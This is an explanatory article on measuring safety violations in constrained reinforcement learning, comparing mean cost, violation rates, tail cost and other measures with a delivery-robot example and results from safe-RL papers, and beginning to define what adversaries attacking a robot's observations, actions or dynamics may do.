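# Measuring and limiting safety violations in reinforcement learning under attack

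## Rewards, safety costs and adversaries in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation of its environment's state, picks an action and gets back a number, the reward, which scores the result. Training adjusts the agent to maximise its total reward. The method suits problems where people know what they want but not how to get it. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) gives the example of chess, where anyone can recognise a win but it is hard to write down how to achieve one.

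Safe reinforcement learning uses a reward and a separate cost, which measures only unsafe behaviour. The agent must earn reward while keeping its total cost within a limit. An agent that does this in ordinary conditions may fail when an adversary tampers with its sensors, motors or surroundings.

### A delivery robot with a budget

As an example, suppose a robot carries parcels across a warehouse floor. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. In practice, the policy is usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability, written π(a|s) for action a in state s. An episode is one complete run of the task, here 1,000 steps. The robot earns reward for moving towards the next drop-off point and for reaching it. Some patches of floor are hazard zones. Each step inside one has a cost of 1, and all other steps have a cost of 0. The budget for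 this cost, d, is 25 per episode.

These figures come from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes its hazards as non-physical circles on the ground, which a robot can drive straight through. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so the agent cannot memorise one safe path. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, by Tetteh and Fleming (2026), still uses the same 1,000 steps and budget of 25. The benchmark suite *CRAX* (2026) also has hazard costs, along with costs for speeding or leaving a permitted region, and lets the user adjust the budget.

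Suppose that in one episode the robot is in one zone from step 100 to step 107, in another from step 430 to step 441, and in a third from step 800 to step 808. That makes 8 + 12 + 9 = 29 unsafe steps, so the episode cost is 29, four more than the budget. This doesn't necessarily mean the robot has broken its constraint, because the constraint usually applies to the average cost over episodes rather than to each one.

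Ray and colleagues argue for limiting a separate cost with a budget instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward for each unsafe step. Nobody can tell before training which penalty will produce the safety level they want. The agent learns to drive through hazards if the penalty is too small, and may learn nothing if it is too large. With a budget, the designer specifies the safety requirement directly and can stop reducing the cost once further reductions would not make the system usefully safer. Ray and colleagues also discuss the objection that a person still has to write the cost function and may write it badly. For example, a warehouse robot that never enters a hazard zone can still run over someone's foot if the cost function doesn't include feet.

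### Adding up reward and cost over time

The cost of 29 is an undiscounted sum: an unsafe step counts the same whether it comes early or late. Much of the theory uses discounted sums instead. The designer picks a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the step at time t counts with weight γ^t, so the total becomes

c_0 + γc_1 + γ²c_2 + …

If a task has no fixed end, the undiscounted total can grow without limit. The two common remedies, according to Stanford's course notes *0. RL Basics*, are to end the episode after a set number of steps or to discount. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step, the discounted total can never exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, however long the run.

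The choice matters a good deal for safety. With γ = 0.99, the episode above has a discounted cost of about 3.0, and the nine steps in the third zone contribute less than 0.003 of that. A robot that incurred no cost for 900 steps and then sat in a hazard for the last 100 would have a discounted cost below 0.01, but its episode cost would be four times the budget. The same constraint, "cost at most d", can therefore set very different limits in two papers. Some papers use both conventions. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, combines a discounted reward with an undiscounted cost budget. The delivery robot's budget of 25 always refers to the undiscounted sum.

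The learning algorithm still uses discounting, through value functions. A value function gives the expected discounted total from a given state onwards when the agent follows its policy. V_r(s) is this total for reward from state s, and V_c(s) is the total for cost. Q_c(s, a) is the expected discounted cost if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Nobody can compute these functions exactly for a robot with continuous sensors and motors, so the algorithm learns an estimate of them, called a critic. Safe reinforcement learning commonly uses a reward critic and a cost critic.

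After each step, the algorithm adds the cost just incurred to γ times the cost critic's estimate for the next state, then moves its estimate for the previous state a little towards that sum. If the robot enters a hazard from a doorway often enough, the estimate rises for the doorway, then for the corridor that leads to it, and then for earlier states. Training then makes actions more probable if the reward critic rates them high and the cost critic rates them low.

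A critic is useful for learning but poorly suited to evaluating the trained policy, because its estimates contain errors and give almost no weight to hazards far in the future. Tetteh and Fleming train their value functions on discounted targets but evaluate each policy by summing the undiscounted costs of complete episodes.

### The constrained problem and its penalty

The standard model that puts reward and cost together is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a reward function, one or more cost functions and a budget for each. Write J_r(π) for the expected total reward of policy π and J_c(π) for its expected cumulative cost, which is the episode cost averaged over all the episodes the policy could produce ("mean cost" for short). The task is then:

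maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

A policy that satisfies the constraint is feasible. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace the theory to Eitan Altman, who showed in 1999 that a CMDP with finitely many states has an optimal policy that does not change over time, though it may have to choose some actions at random. A simplified version of the delivery robot shows why. Let there be two routes. The fast one earns a reward of 30 per episode and passes through a hazard zone for 50 steps; the slow one earns 20 and avoids the zone. Always going fast breaks the budget, and always going slow wastes it. The best policy tosses a fair coin, for a mean reward of 25 and a mean cost of exactly 25. (Half of its episodes cost twice the budget, which is why violation rates and the cost of the worst episodes need measures of their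 own.)

To find such a policy, most algorithms turn the constraint into a penalty. They introduce a Lagrange multiplier, a weight λ ≥ 0, and work with

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d).

For a fixed λ, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc at each step. Kushwaha and colleagues describe λ as a price. In the two-route example, the fast route is worth 30 − 50λ and the slow one 20, so they tie at λ = 0.2. The robot should always take the fast route if λ is below 0.2 and always take the slow route if λ is above it.

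The algorithm does not know the right price in advance and adjusts it as it goes, by the rule

λ ← λ + α(J_c(π) − d),

with α a small step size and λ never allowed below zero. Say α = 0.001 and λ starts at 0. The robot goes fast, its mean cost is 50, and each update adds 0.001 × 25 = 0.025 to the price. After eight updates λ reaches 0.2. One more update and the slow route wins, mean cost falls to 0, and the same rule brings λ down again. In this idealised case λ hovers around the correct value while the policy flips between too risky and too cautious. A neural network changes more gradually than this, but the example shows how the policy in hand when training stops can be on the wrong side of the budget.

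Tetteh and Fleming state that with neural networks the Lagrangian does not guarantee the constraint, and measurements of how well it works are mixed. Ray and colleagues tested two Lagrangian methods on 18 Safety Gym tasks, and both kept to the budget more or less reliably. Their average excess over the budget was 2 to 3% of the excess from an agent trained without a constraint, though they also earned only 24% and 33% of that agent's reward. One of the two methods, TRPO-Lagrangian, did much worse in Tetteh and Fleming's evaluation. On a navigation task with the same budget of 25, its finished policies had a mean cost of 47. The studies used different software and procedures. Tetteh and Fleming ran finished policies in fresh episodes, while Ray and colleagues took their figures from the end of training. Even so, training a policy with a constrained algorithm is weak evidence that the policy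 meets the constraint, even when no one attacks it.

### Why attacks on safety are a separate question

An adversary is anything that chooses disturbances to harm the agent. It may be a person who has broken into a robot's network, or a search procedure that a tester runs to find the most damaging sensor error within some range. It can disturb the agent's observations, its actions or the way the environment responds, and any useful definition limits how large these disturbances can be.

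Earlier work on attacked agents mostly measured how much reward they lost. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) studied cost instead. Their adversary made small changes to the policy's input without changing the true state of the environment. In one task, a simulated car earned reward for driving fast between two boundaries and incurred cost for crossing them or exceeding a speed limit. Without an attack, the car averaged a reward of 561 and a cost of 0.16 per episode. Under an attack designed to raise cost, reward rose to 625 and cost to 184, so someone monitoring only reward would have concluded that the car was doing better.

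This can happen because the optimal policy of a CMDP earns the most reward of all the policies within the budget, so any policy that earns more must be over the budget. Liu and colleagues call such policies tempting. If false observations increase an optimal agent's reward, they must also make it unsafe. The argument holds exactly only for an optimal policy, which training rarely produces, but the car's figures fit it well.

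Liu and colleagues also tried an older attack that picks the false observation that most changes the policy's choice of action. It cut reward effectively but did little to raise cost, perhaps because an agent that performs badly also stays away from the risky regions. Sometimes both measures get worse. On a task where the car had to drive in a circle without leaving a safe area, the cost-raising attack reduced reward from 447 to 248 and raised cost from 1.3 to 38.6. The change in reward is therefore a poor guide to the change in cost.

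Shifting the delivery robot's reported position by a few centimetres could send it through the edge of a hazard zone it should skirt, while every parcel still arrives on time. The tester has to count costs from the robot's true position, because the falsified readings may show a clear floor. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) does this and uses reward as a separate measure of task performance. It also reports cost per step and how often episodes end early, which total cost doesn't show. If each step costs at most 1, an attack that tips the robot over after 50 steps limits that episode's cost to 50, though it may well do more damage than an attack that lets the robot wander through hazards for much longer.

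Neither of the standard models is enough on its own to describe safety under attack. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez compare the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which sets a cost budget but assumes one fixed environment, with the robust Markov decision process. The robust model maximises reward under the worst environment dynamics in a given set, but it has no cost budget. Safety under attack requires the agent to stay within its cost budget even under the worst dynamics in the set.

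### Violations during training and after it

A learning agent has to try things, and some of what it tries is unsafe. Ray and colleagues trained their simpler robots for 10 million steps each. Even a robot that just met the budget of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000 would spend 250,000 steps in hazard zones during training. This is harmless in a simulator but would not be harmless with a physical robot. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) announcement therefore asks for algorithms that are safe even while learning, so that a self-driving car, for example, could learn to avoid accidents without having any.

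Ray and colleagues measure safety during training as total cost divided by total steps over the whole of training, and report it separately from the mean cost of the final policy. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) proposes a measure based on how many unsafe steps occur in a row, because one long stay in a hazard and many brief ones can have the same total. According to *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), many CMDP methods are safe only once training has converged. The paper's own algorithm requires J_c(π_n) ≤ d for the policy π_n used in every training episode n. To guarantee this, the designer must start with a model of the environment good enough to certify at least one safe policy before learning begins.

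The decision to put the robot on the warehouse floor depends mainly on the finished policy. Its parameters no longer change, and a tester can run it in simulation, with or without an adversary, for as many episodes as the computing budget allows. The training record alone is not enough to judge whether the finished policy is safe. A policy that drove through thousands of hazards while learning may now avoid them all. Even a record with no violations doesn't show how a policy responds to false sensor readings, because it may never have received one in training.

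To assess a policy, the tester chooses a safety measure, defines what the adversary may do, and expresses the budget as a limit on the worst cost that such an adversary can cause. The tester then attacks the policy and counts violations over enough episodes to know the error in the count. Since no attack is certain to be the worst one, the tester also looks for a provable upper limit on the cost. A policy that fails must be retrained and put through the same tests again.

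## Choosing between mean cost, violation rate and tail cost

Most published results in safe reinforcement learning use mean cost. *CRAX*, for example, counts a policy as safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes stays below 25, and tests no other definition of safety. A mean cost of 10 could come from a robot that clips the corner of a hazard zone on every run, or from one that nearly always avoids the zone but occasionally gets stuck in the middle of it. The two robots will be about equally worn after a year if the zone is a dusty patch that slowly clogs the wheels, but if people stand there, the robot that clips it on every run will endanger someone far more often.

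### Five measures of the same episodes

Let c_t be the cost of step t and N the number of steps in an episode. The episode cost is

C = c_0 + c_1 + … + c_{N−1}.

C varies between episodes. Write E for an average over all the episodes the policy could produce, and P for the share of those episodes that have some property. The mean cost is then

J_c(π) = E[C].

The unsafe-episode rate is P(C > 0), the share of episodes with at least one unsafe step. The over-budget rate is P(C > d), the share of episodes whose cost exceeds the budget d. If each unsafe step costs 1, the per-step violation rate is the total cost of all test episodes divided by their total number of steps.

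Papers often use "violation rate" without saying which measure they mean, and some use it for a different measure altogether. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the proportion of constraint violations during training, so its figures can't be compared with the unsafe-episode rate of a finished policy. The paper usefully also reports the average cost and the average size of the violations. On one task, two of its algorithms had similar average costs of 20.5 and 21.6, but violation rates of 29% and 47%. The algorithm with the lower rate had slightly larger violations on average.

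Tail cost, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes:

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1.

F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a fraction u of episodes do not exceed. In a test of 100 episodes with α = 0.1, the tester averages the ten highest episode costs. Tetteh and Fleming compute this average and call a policy tail-safe if it is within the budget.

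They illustrate the difference from mean cost with a policy that has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other 10. The table compares it with two other policies for the delivery robot, which has 1,000 steps per episode and a budget of 25. All three have the same mean cost.

| Costs in 100 episodes | Mean cost | Unsafe-episode rate | Over-budget rate | Per-step violation rate | CVaR, worst 10% |
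|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 at 0, ten at 100 | 10 | 10% | 10% | 1% | 100 |
| All at 10 | 10 | 100% | 0% | 1% | 10 |
| 99 at 0, one at 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 100 |

All three policies have mean costs well below the budget of 25. The unsafe-episode rate ranks the policy with a single disastrous episode best and the policy that always costs 10 worst. The over-budget rate and the tail cost both rank the policy that always costs 10 best. The tail cost of the worst 10% of episodes does not separate the other two policies, even though one of them left the robot in a hazard for an entire run. To separate them, the tester would need the tail cost of the worst 1%, which is 1,000 for that policy and 100 for the other.

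A standard Lagrangian method doesn't distinguish the three either. It raises or lowers its multiplier according to J_c(π) − d, which is −15 in every row, so training would reduce the penalty on unsafe steps equally for all of them.

### What one measure implies about another

Mean cost is the unsafe-episode rate times the average cost of an unsafe episode:

E[C] = P(C > 0) × E[C | C > 0].

The mean cost is the unsafe-episode rate times the average cost of an unsafe episode, which is 10% × 100 in the first row of the table and 100% × 10 in the second. Limiting the mean cost therefore does little to limit how often the robot is unsafe. But if each unsafe step costs 1, the unsafe-episode rate cannot exceed the mean cost, because every unsafe episode costs at least 1.

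This is a special case of Markov's inequality. For a cost that is never negative, and any a > 0,

P(C ≥ a) ≤ E[C]/a.

If costs are nonnegative and the mean cost per episode is at most δ, then at most a fraction δ/a of episodes can have a cost of a or more, because each of those episodes adds at least a to the total. When the cost is the number of unsafe steps, setting a = 1 shows that an expected number of at most δ guarantees that at most a fraction δ of episodes are unsafe.

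Suppose the warehouse wants no more than 5% of episodes to include an unsafe step. Setting δ = 0.05 guarantees this by limiting the robot to an average of one unsafe step per 20 episodes. The usual budget of 25 per episode would allow 500, so the guarantee requires a budget 500 times smaller.

A mean cost of 25 guarantees almost nothing about either episode rate. Markov's inequality limits the unsafe-episode rate only to 2,500%, so every episode could be unsafe. An over-budget episode has a cost of at least 26, so the limit on the over-budget rate is 25/26, or about 96%. A robot could reach that limit by spending 26 steps in hazards in 25 of every 26 episodes and none in the other. To guarantee that at most 5% of episodes go over budget, the designer would need a mean cost of at most 0.05 × 26 = 1.3.

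A low rate of unsafe episodes also doesn't guarantee a low mean cost. An unsafe episode can cost up to 1,000, so a policy with an unsafe-episode rate of 5% can have a mean cost of 50, twice the budget of 25. A policy can therefore meet either the 5% limit or the mean budget and fail the other.

A policy that keeps its tail cost (CVaR at 10%) within budget also keeps its mean cost within budget, because the worst 10% of episodes cost at least as much on average as all episodes do. Fewer than 10% of its episodes exceed the budget, since otherwise every episode in the worst tenth would be over. The worst tenth also can't account for more than the total cost, so tail cost is at most ten times the mean. For example, a mean cost of 2.5 guarantees a tail cost of at most 25.

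These conversions are conservative because they hold for every possible pattern of costs. A policy with a mean cost of 15 may well be tail-safe, but the tester has to check the individual episodes to know.

### What the guarantee costs in reward

A small enough mean cost guarantees a low violation rate, so a designer could train with an ordinary mean-cost algorithm and a very small budget. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much reward this could waste. They call a policy (1 − δ)-safe if the agent stays in a given safe set for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ, which is the same as an unsafe-episode rate of at most δ. The cumulative form instead requires the average share of safe steps in an N-step episode to be at least 1 − δ/N. This is equivalent to the condition from Markov's inequality,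 that the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ.

Let R_rate be the best reward possible under the limit on the unsafe-episode rate, and R_sum the best reward possible under the cumulative form. Chen and colleagues prove that

R_sum ≤ R_rate ≤ R_sum + λ*δ(N − 1)/N,

where λ* is the optimal Lagrange multiplier for the cumulative problem.

The left-hand inequality holds because any policy that satisfies the cumulative form also satisfies the rate limit. For the right-hand inequality, the proof loosens the cumulative constraint until it admits every (1 − δ)-safe policy. If at least 1 − δ of episodes are safe throughout, the average share of safe steps is at least 1 − δ, so the proof lowers the required share to 1 − δ, a change of δ − δ/N. Multiplying this change by the Lagrange multiplier λ* gives an upper bound on the reward it could add. The proof assumes that the policy can be any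 function from states to action probabilities. A large neural network only approximates this, which adds an error that shrinks as the network grows.

The two-route robot, which earns 30 on the fast route with 50 unsafe steps or 20 on the slow route with none, shows what is at stake. Under a mean budget of 25 it could earn 25. The stricter limits allow less:

- With an unsafe-episode rate of at most 5%, it can take the fast route in 5% of episodes, for a reward of 20.5.
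- With an expected 0.05 unsafe steps per episode, it can take the fast route once in 1,000 episodes, for a reward of 20.01.

Using the cumulative form to guarantee the 5% rate therefore loses 0.49 of reward. The bound from Chen and colleagues is much larger. Raising the share of safe steps by one percentage point lowers this robot's reward by 2 units, so λ* is 200 and the bound is 200 × 0.05 × 0.999, or 9.99. If the hazard on the fast route were a single step long, the two forms would allow the same behaviour and the loss would be zero. The cumulative form loses reward when unsafe steps come in clusters, because a few episodes use up the robot's allowance even though each would count only once towards the rate.

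Chen and colleagues point out that the bound shrinks as δ approaches zero, and that the two problems are the same at δ = 0. They caution that λ* itself depends on δ. The value of λ* is large when the constraint is hard to satisfy, which is probably when the designer most wants to know the answer.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also stress that meeting the cumulative form guarantees the rate limit, but a policy can meet the rate limit without meeting the cumulative form. They still used the cumulative form to train their own policies in simulation before running them on real robots, because training directly on the probability tended to stall. They suggest the cause may be a sparse signal. It shows only whether a whole episode was safe, not which of several hundred actions to change.

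Their replacement gives each unsafe step a cost of 1 − δ/N and each safe step a credit of up to δ/N, and requires the expected total to be at most zero. For the delivery robot with δ = 0.05, an unsafe step costs 0.99995 and a safe step earns a credit of at most 0.00005, so about 20 completely safe episodes are needed to offset one unsafe step. The credit is smaller near the edge of the safe set, which encourages the robot to stay away from that edge.

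They also found that discounting worked better in practice, though it weakens the guarantee. The constraint then guarantees a violation rate of at most δκ instead of δ, where κ is the average of γ^−k over the steps k = 0 to N − 1. For a 1,000-step episode and γ = 0.9999, a 5% limit becomes about 5.3%. With γ = 0.99, κ is about 2,300 and the 5% limit guarantees nothing, because violations late in the episode have almost no weight. Dividing the allowance per step by κ restores the original guarantee, but at γ = 0.99 that would make an already strict constraint about 2,300 times stricter.

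Mestres and colleagues then judged the policies by the share of episodes with at least one violation. On a squatting task, a simulated humanoid robot had to keep its base at least 0.4 metres above the ground. Their method had fewer violations than PPO-Lagrangian, a standard Lagrangian algorithm, at a very similar reward. Their formal guarantees did not cover these runs, partly because the experiments used fewer episodes per update than the theory requires. The result still supports training with a constraint on a sum and testing on a rate, but meeting the training constraint does not prove that the rate is low.

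### For and against mean cost

Mean cost is appealing largely because it is a sum, so the cost critic can learn it one step at a time, whatever happened earlier in the episode. With an unsafe-episode rate, the value of the next step depends on whether the robot has already entered a hazard, because entering a second one doesn't raise the rate. A robot trained on this rate alone would therefore gain nothing by avoiding further hazards in that episode. The designer can end the episode at the first violation or add a record of past violations to the observation, but either change makes the task different from the one the robot will face in the warehouse.

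Mean cost can also reflect how bad a violation is. In the Pathway task of *CRAX*, a walking robot incurs a higher cost the further its foot goes into a hazard zone, so touching the edge adds less cost than landing in the middle. The unsafe-episode rate would count either one as an unsafe episode.

The main argument against mean cost is that good episodes can offset bad ones. Chen and colleagues note that a mean-cost constraint even permits a violation in every episode if the total is small enough, whereas a single collision is unacceptable for a self-driving car. In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) consider a budget for the whole episode suitable for energy and other resource use, but a limit at every step indispensable for avoiding accidents and damage.

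Zhang and colleagues argue that setting the budget close to zero often fails in training, because the agent either stops improving or ends up over the budget anyway. With thousands of steps per episode, a tiny budget is easy to break, and it is hard to tell which action broke it. They instead limit the discounted future cost at every state the agent visits. They set the limit at 0.1, with a cost of 1 per unsafe step, and calculate that this makes the agent look at least 100 steps ahead. A car would then have to brake well before it reached an obstacle, whereas a limit on the current step alone might take effect only when it was too late to stop.

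The unsafe-episode rate depends on the length of the episode. If each step has an independent 0.005% chance of being unsafe, the rate is about 4.9% over 1,000 steps and about 39% over 10,000, though the risk per step is the same. A rate per episode therefore means little unless the tester also gives the episode length, which should ideally match a real shift or journey.

Mean cost can look low because episodes end early, as with the robot that tips over after 50 steps. In an experiment by Eckel and colleagues, a simulated one-legged hopper had to stay under a speed limit. Early in training, the algorithm TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower episode cost than another algorithm, SAC-LB, but its episodes were much shorter and its unsafe stretches were longer as a share of the episode.

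### Long violations and violations that cancel out

The per-step rate corrects for episode length but not for how the unsafe steps are arranged. If the danger is a motor that overheats, one 29-step stay in a hazard zone is worse than the delivery robot's three stays of 8, 12 and 9 steps.

To measure this, Eckel and colleagues divide the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps by the length of the episode. The three short stays score 12/1,000 = 0.012, and the single long one scores 0.029. To assess training, they take the highest score in each batch of episodes that the algorithm collects between updates, and average these scores over each third of training. They can also average only the worst batches, as CVaR does with episodes. They call the result the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC.

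On the hardest test task, with episodes of at most 50 steps, CPO and WCSAC both had a cost rate of 0.11 per step over training. CPO tries to keep each policy update within the cost limit, while WCSAC limits the CVaR of cost. In the last third of training, EMCC was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC, so WCSAC's agent was still spending long unbroken periods in the forbidden region. The comparison was somewhat unfair to CPO because it collected ten episodes per batch and WCSAC collected one, and the highest of ten scores tends to be higher than a single score. Yet WCSAC's final policy was safer, with a mean cost of 0.01 against 8.28 for CPO and a limit of 5.

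A low EMCC can also be misleading. TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC later in training on several of these tasks because its agent had learned to cross the forbidden region by the shortest path. This kept each run of consecutive violations short, but the finished policies still had a mean cost of about 9, well over the limit. Because EMCC measures only the longest run, it is useful alongside a measure of total cost but is a poor substitute for one.

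Another way to stop safe behaviour from offsetting unsafe behaviour is to count only the amount by which a cost exceeds its limit. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, do this at each step. They give each state a cost c(s) between 0 and 1 and set a threshold τ. The violation is

(c(s) − τ)_+ = max{c(s) − τ, 0},

called the positive part. They add this up over every step of every training episode. Suppose τ is 0.5 and a robot visits two states with costs of 0.9 and 0.1. The plain differences are +0.4 and −0.4, which sum to zero. The positive parts sum to 0.4.

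A tester can apply the same operation to whole episodes to get the average overrun, E[(C − d)_+]. In the example with ten episodes at 100, each of the ten is 75 over the budget, so the average overrun is 7.5. It is zero for the policy that always costs 10, and 9.75 for the policy with one episode at 1,000. This measure depends on both how often episodes go over the budget and by how much. It also limits the tail cost, because the mean cost of the worst 10% of episodes is at most the budget plus ten times the average overrun. In the first example that limit is 25 + 75 = 100, which equals the tail cost.

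Xiong and colleagues want policies that never enter an unsafe state, which is a hard standard to meet. The agent must also avoid any state from which every action has some chance of leading to an unsafe one, any state from which every action might lead to one of those, and so on. If the floor is slippery enough, the starting point may be such a state, and then no policy qualifies. Xiong and colleagues have to assume that it isn't. A limit of 5%, or even 0.01%, on the unsafe-episode rate can be met in some cases where zero is impossible.

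Offsetting also arises when developers fine-tune a language model with reinforcement learning, where each answer is like a short episode. Suppose a scoring model gives harmless answers a negative harm score and harmful ones a positive score, and training must keep the average at or below zero. Nine answers at −1 and one at +8 average −0.1, which satisfies the constraint even though one answer in ten is harmful. The algorithm could even lower the average by making the harmless answers more cautious while leaving the harmful one unchanged. If only the positive part of each score counts, the harmless answers score zero and the average is 0.8, which violates the constraint. The answers would also violate any limit below 10% on the share that are harmful. Both measures still depend on the scoring model, which can miss harm altogether.

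### How large the tail is in practice

Tetteh and Fleming tested how much the choice of measure matters for policies that current algorithms actually produce. They trained five algorithms on three navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, and ran each finished policy for 100 new episodes. Three of the algorithms were Lagrangian methods. The other two, CPO and FOCOPS, build the cost limit into each policy update. Only one of the tasks, PointGoal1, had results for all five:

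| Algorithm on PointGoal1 | Return (total reward) | Mean cost | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

The results cover nine combinations of algorithm and task across the three tasks, with one to four training runs per combination. None of the combinations was tail-safe, and their tail costs ranged from 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget of 25.

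Mean cost alone was enough to reject eight of the nine combinations, because their means were between 47 and 87. Tail cost changes the decision only for CPO on PointGoal1, where the mean was 19 and the tail was 139. CPO's policies also barely did the task, with a return of 2.9 compared with about 25 for three other algorithms.

The same pattern appears in a second set of tests, most clearly on PointPush1, where the robot has to push a box to a goal. Tetteh and Fleming's algorithm, OQ-SAC, had a mean cost of 20 and a tail cost of 204 on this task. They give the ratio of tail to mean as 10.2, but the true ratio can't exceed ten, so the excess must come from rounding the mean. A ratio of ten means that practically all of the cost fell in the worst tenth of episodes. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean of 8 and a tail of 76. Both algorithms had a return of about zero. These results would fit a robot that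 hardly moves, usually on clear floor but occasionally inside a hazard, although the paper doesn't establish that this happened.

There is solid evidence that a policy with a low mean cost can still have a high tail cost, but in navigation it comes mostly from policies that nobody would deploy. The policies that did the task well were unsafe most of the time, and their worst tenth of episodes accounted for only about a quarter of their total cost.

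A violation rate can also mislead, as a single-run experiment with different numbers of hazards shows. With one hazard, 10% of episodes were over budget and the tail cost was 41. With two hazards, only 6% were over budget, but the tail cost was nearly three times as high, at 116. Four of the worst ten episodes with two hazards were within budget, so the other six must have had an average cost of at least 177. The two-hazard policy also had a much lower return, −0.4 compared with 27.9.

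Stricter constraints did not solve the safety problem in the navigation tasks. Tetteh and Fleming tried four approaches, including one that showed the agent how much of its cost budget was left and another whose cost critic predicted the full distribution of future costs instead of just the mean. As they penalised cost more heavily on PointGoal1, return fell towards zero while the tail cost stayed above about 130.

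The results were much better on locomotion tasks, where a simulated robot has to run without exceeding a speed limit. OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every training run on three of the four tasks and in four of five runs on the last, where the other run had a tail cost of 28.3. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, OQ-SAC had a tail cost of 0 and a return of 2,868, while SAC-Lagrangian had a tail cost of 597 when trained with the usual budget of 25. Training SAC-Lagrangian with a mean budget of 10 brought its tail cost within 25, with a return of 1,693, though this was a single run. That budget is four times the 2.5 needed for a guarantee, so the cautious conversion was stricter than necessary for this policy.

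Tetteh and Fleming suggest that tail cost can be controlled when a policy can often produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. In locomotion tasks, a runner can slow down a little and still cover ground. In cluttered navigation, safe episodes either earned very little or were rare. On one such task, OQ-SAC stayed within budget in only 7% of episodes. They call this an association, because at least one method succeeded on every locomotion task and none succeeded on any navigation task. Most results come from only three training runs, and each run's tail figure is an average of only ten episodes.

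### Matching the measure to the requirement

A tester who records the cost of every step can calculate all of these measures from the same episodes, so there is little reason to publish only one. The tester should still choose the measure and threshold for passing before seeing the results, because with this many measures a weak policy will probably pass at least one. A simulated adversary should try to worsen the chosen measure, since the attack that most increases mean cost may not be the one that makes the most episodes unsafe.

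| Requirement | Measure to limit | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Keep total wear, energy use or exposure low over many runs | Mean cost | A few very bad episodes |
| Avoid an event that is unacceptable even once, such as hitting a person | Unsafe-episode rate, for a stated episode length | How serious each event was |
| Keep each run within its own allowance, such as one battery charge | Over-budget rate | How far the bad runs went over |
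| Limit the damage in the worst runs | CVaR, for a stated fraction of episodes | A single disaster among milder bad runs |
| Compare runs of different lengths | Per-step violation rate | Whether the unsafe steps fell in a few episodes or many |
| Prevent harm that builds up without a break, such as overheating | Longest run of unsafe steps | Many short violations |
| Respect a limit at every moment, such as a maximum speed | Sum of positive-part violations | Whether there was one large violation or many small ones |

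## Defining what the adversary may do

A policy's worst-case cost is the highest cost it incurs under any permitted disturbance, so two testers who permit different disturbances can give the same policy very different scores. Before running an attack, the tester has to decide which part of the system the adversary may disturb, by how much, how the disturbances may change from step to step, and what the adversary knows about the policy.

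### Where the disturbance enters

| What the adversary changes | Notation | Delivery-robot example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The policy receives ν(s) instead of s | The positioning system places the robot 5 cm too far left |
| Action | The environment executes a + η instead of a | One wheel turns slightly faster than the policy commanded |
| Transition dynamics | The next state follows some P in an uncertainty set U | A wet floor lengthens the braking distance |
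| Another agent's behaviour | The next state is f(s, a, ā) + ω, with ā = π̄(s) | A forklift driver cuts across the robot's path |
| Training data | Training or testing uses m(D, k) instead of D | Someone adds k made-up runs to the robot's logs |

An observation attack changes the state the robot observes from s to ν(s), so the robot picks its action from π(a|ν(s)) while its true state remains s. Liu and colleagues prove that an adversary gains nothing by choosing ν(s) at random, because some fixed rule always does at least as much damage.

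This adversary can only make the robot do what its policy would already do somewhere nearby. For a policy that picks one definite action per observation, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, write the set of actions within the adversary's reach as

Ω(s, π) = {π(s̃) : s̃ is a permitted false observation of s}.

If the policy steers left or goes straight for every position within 5 cm of the true one, a position reading that is off by up to 5 cm cannot make the robot reverse.

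An action attack adds an error η to the command, so it can produce movements that the policy would never output. But the robot's next observation is correct, so the policy has a chance to undo the damage. Under an observation attack, the policy may never receive an observation that reveals the error.

For the dynamics, the tester specifies a set U of possible environments. Suppose the robot travels at 1.5 metres per second and the coefficient of friction between its locked wheels and the floor is between 0.3 and 0.8. The robot then needs between 14 and 38 cm to stop. A policy that brakes 20 cm before a hazard zone will stop in time on a dry floor but slide into the zone on a wet one.

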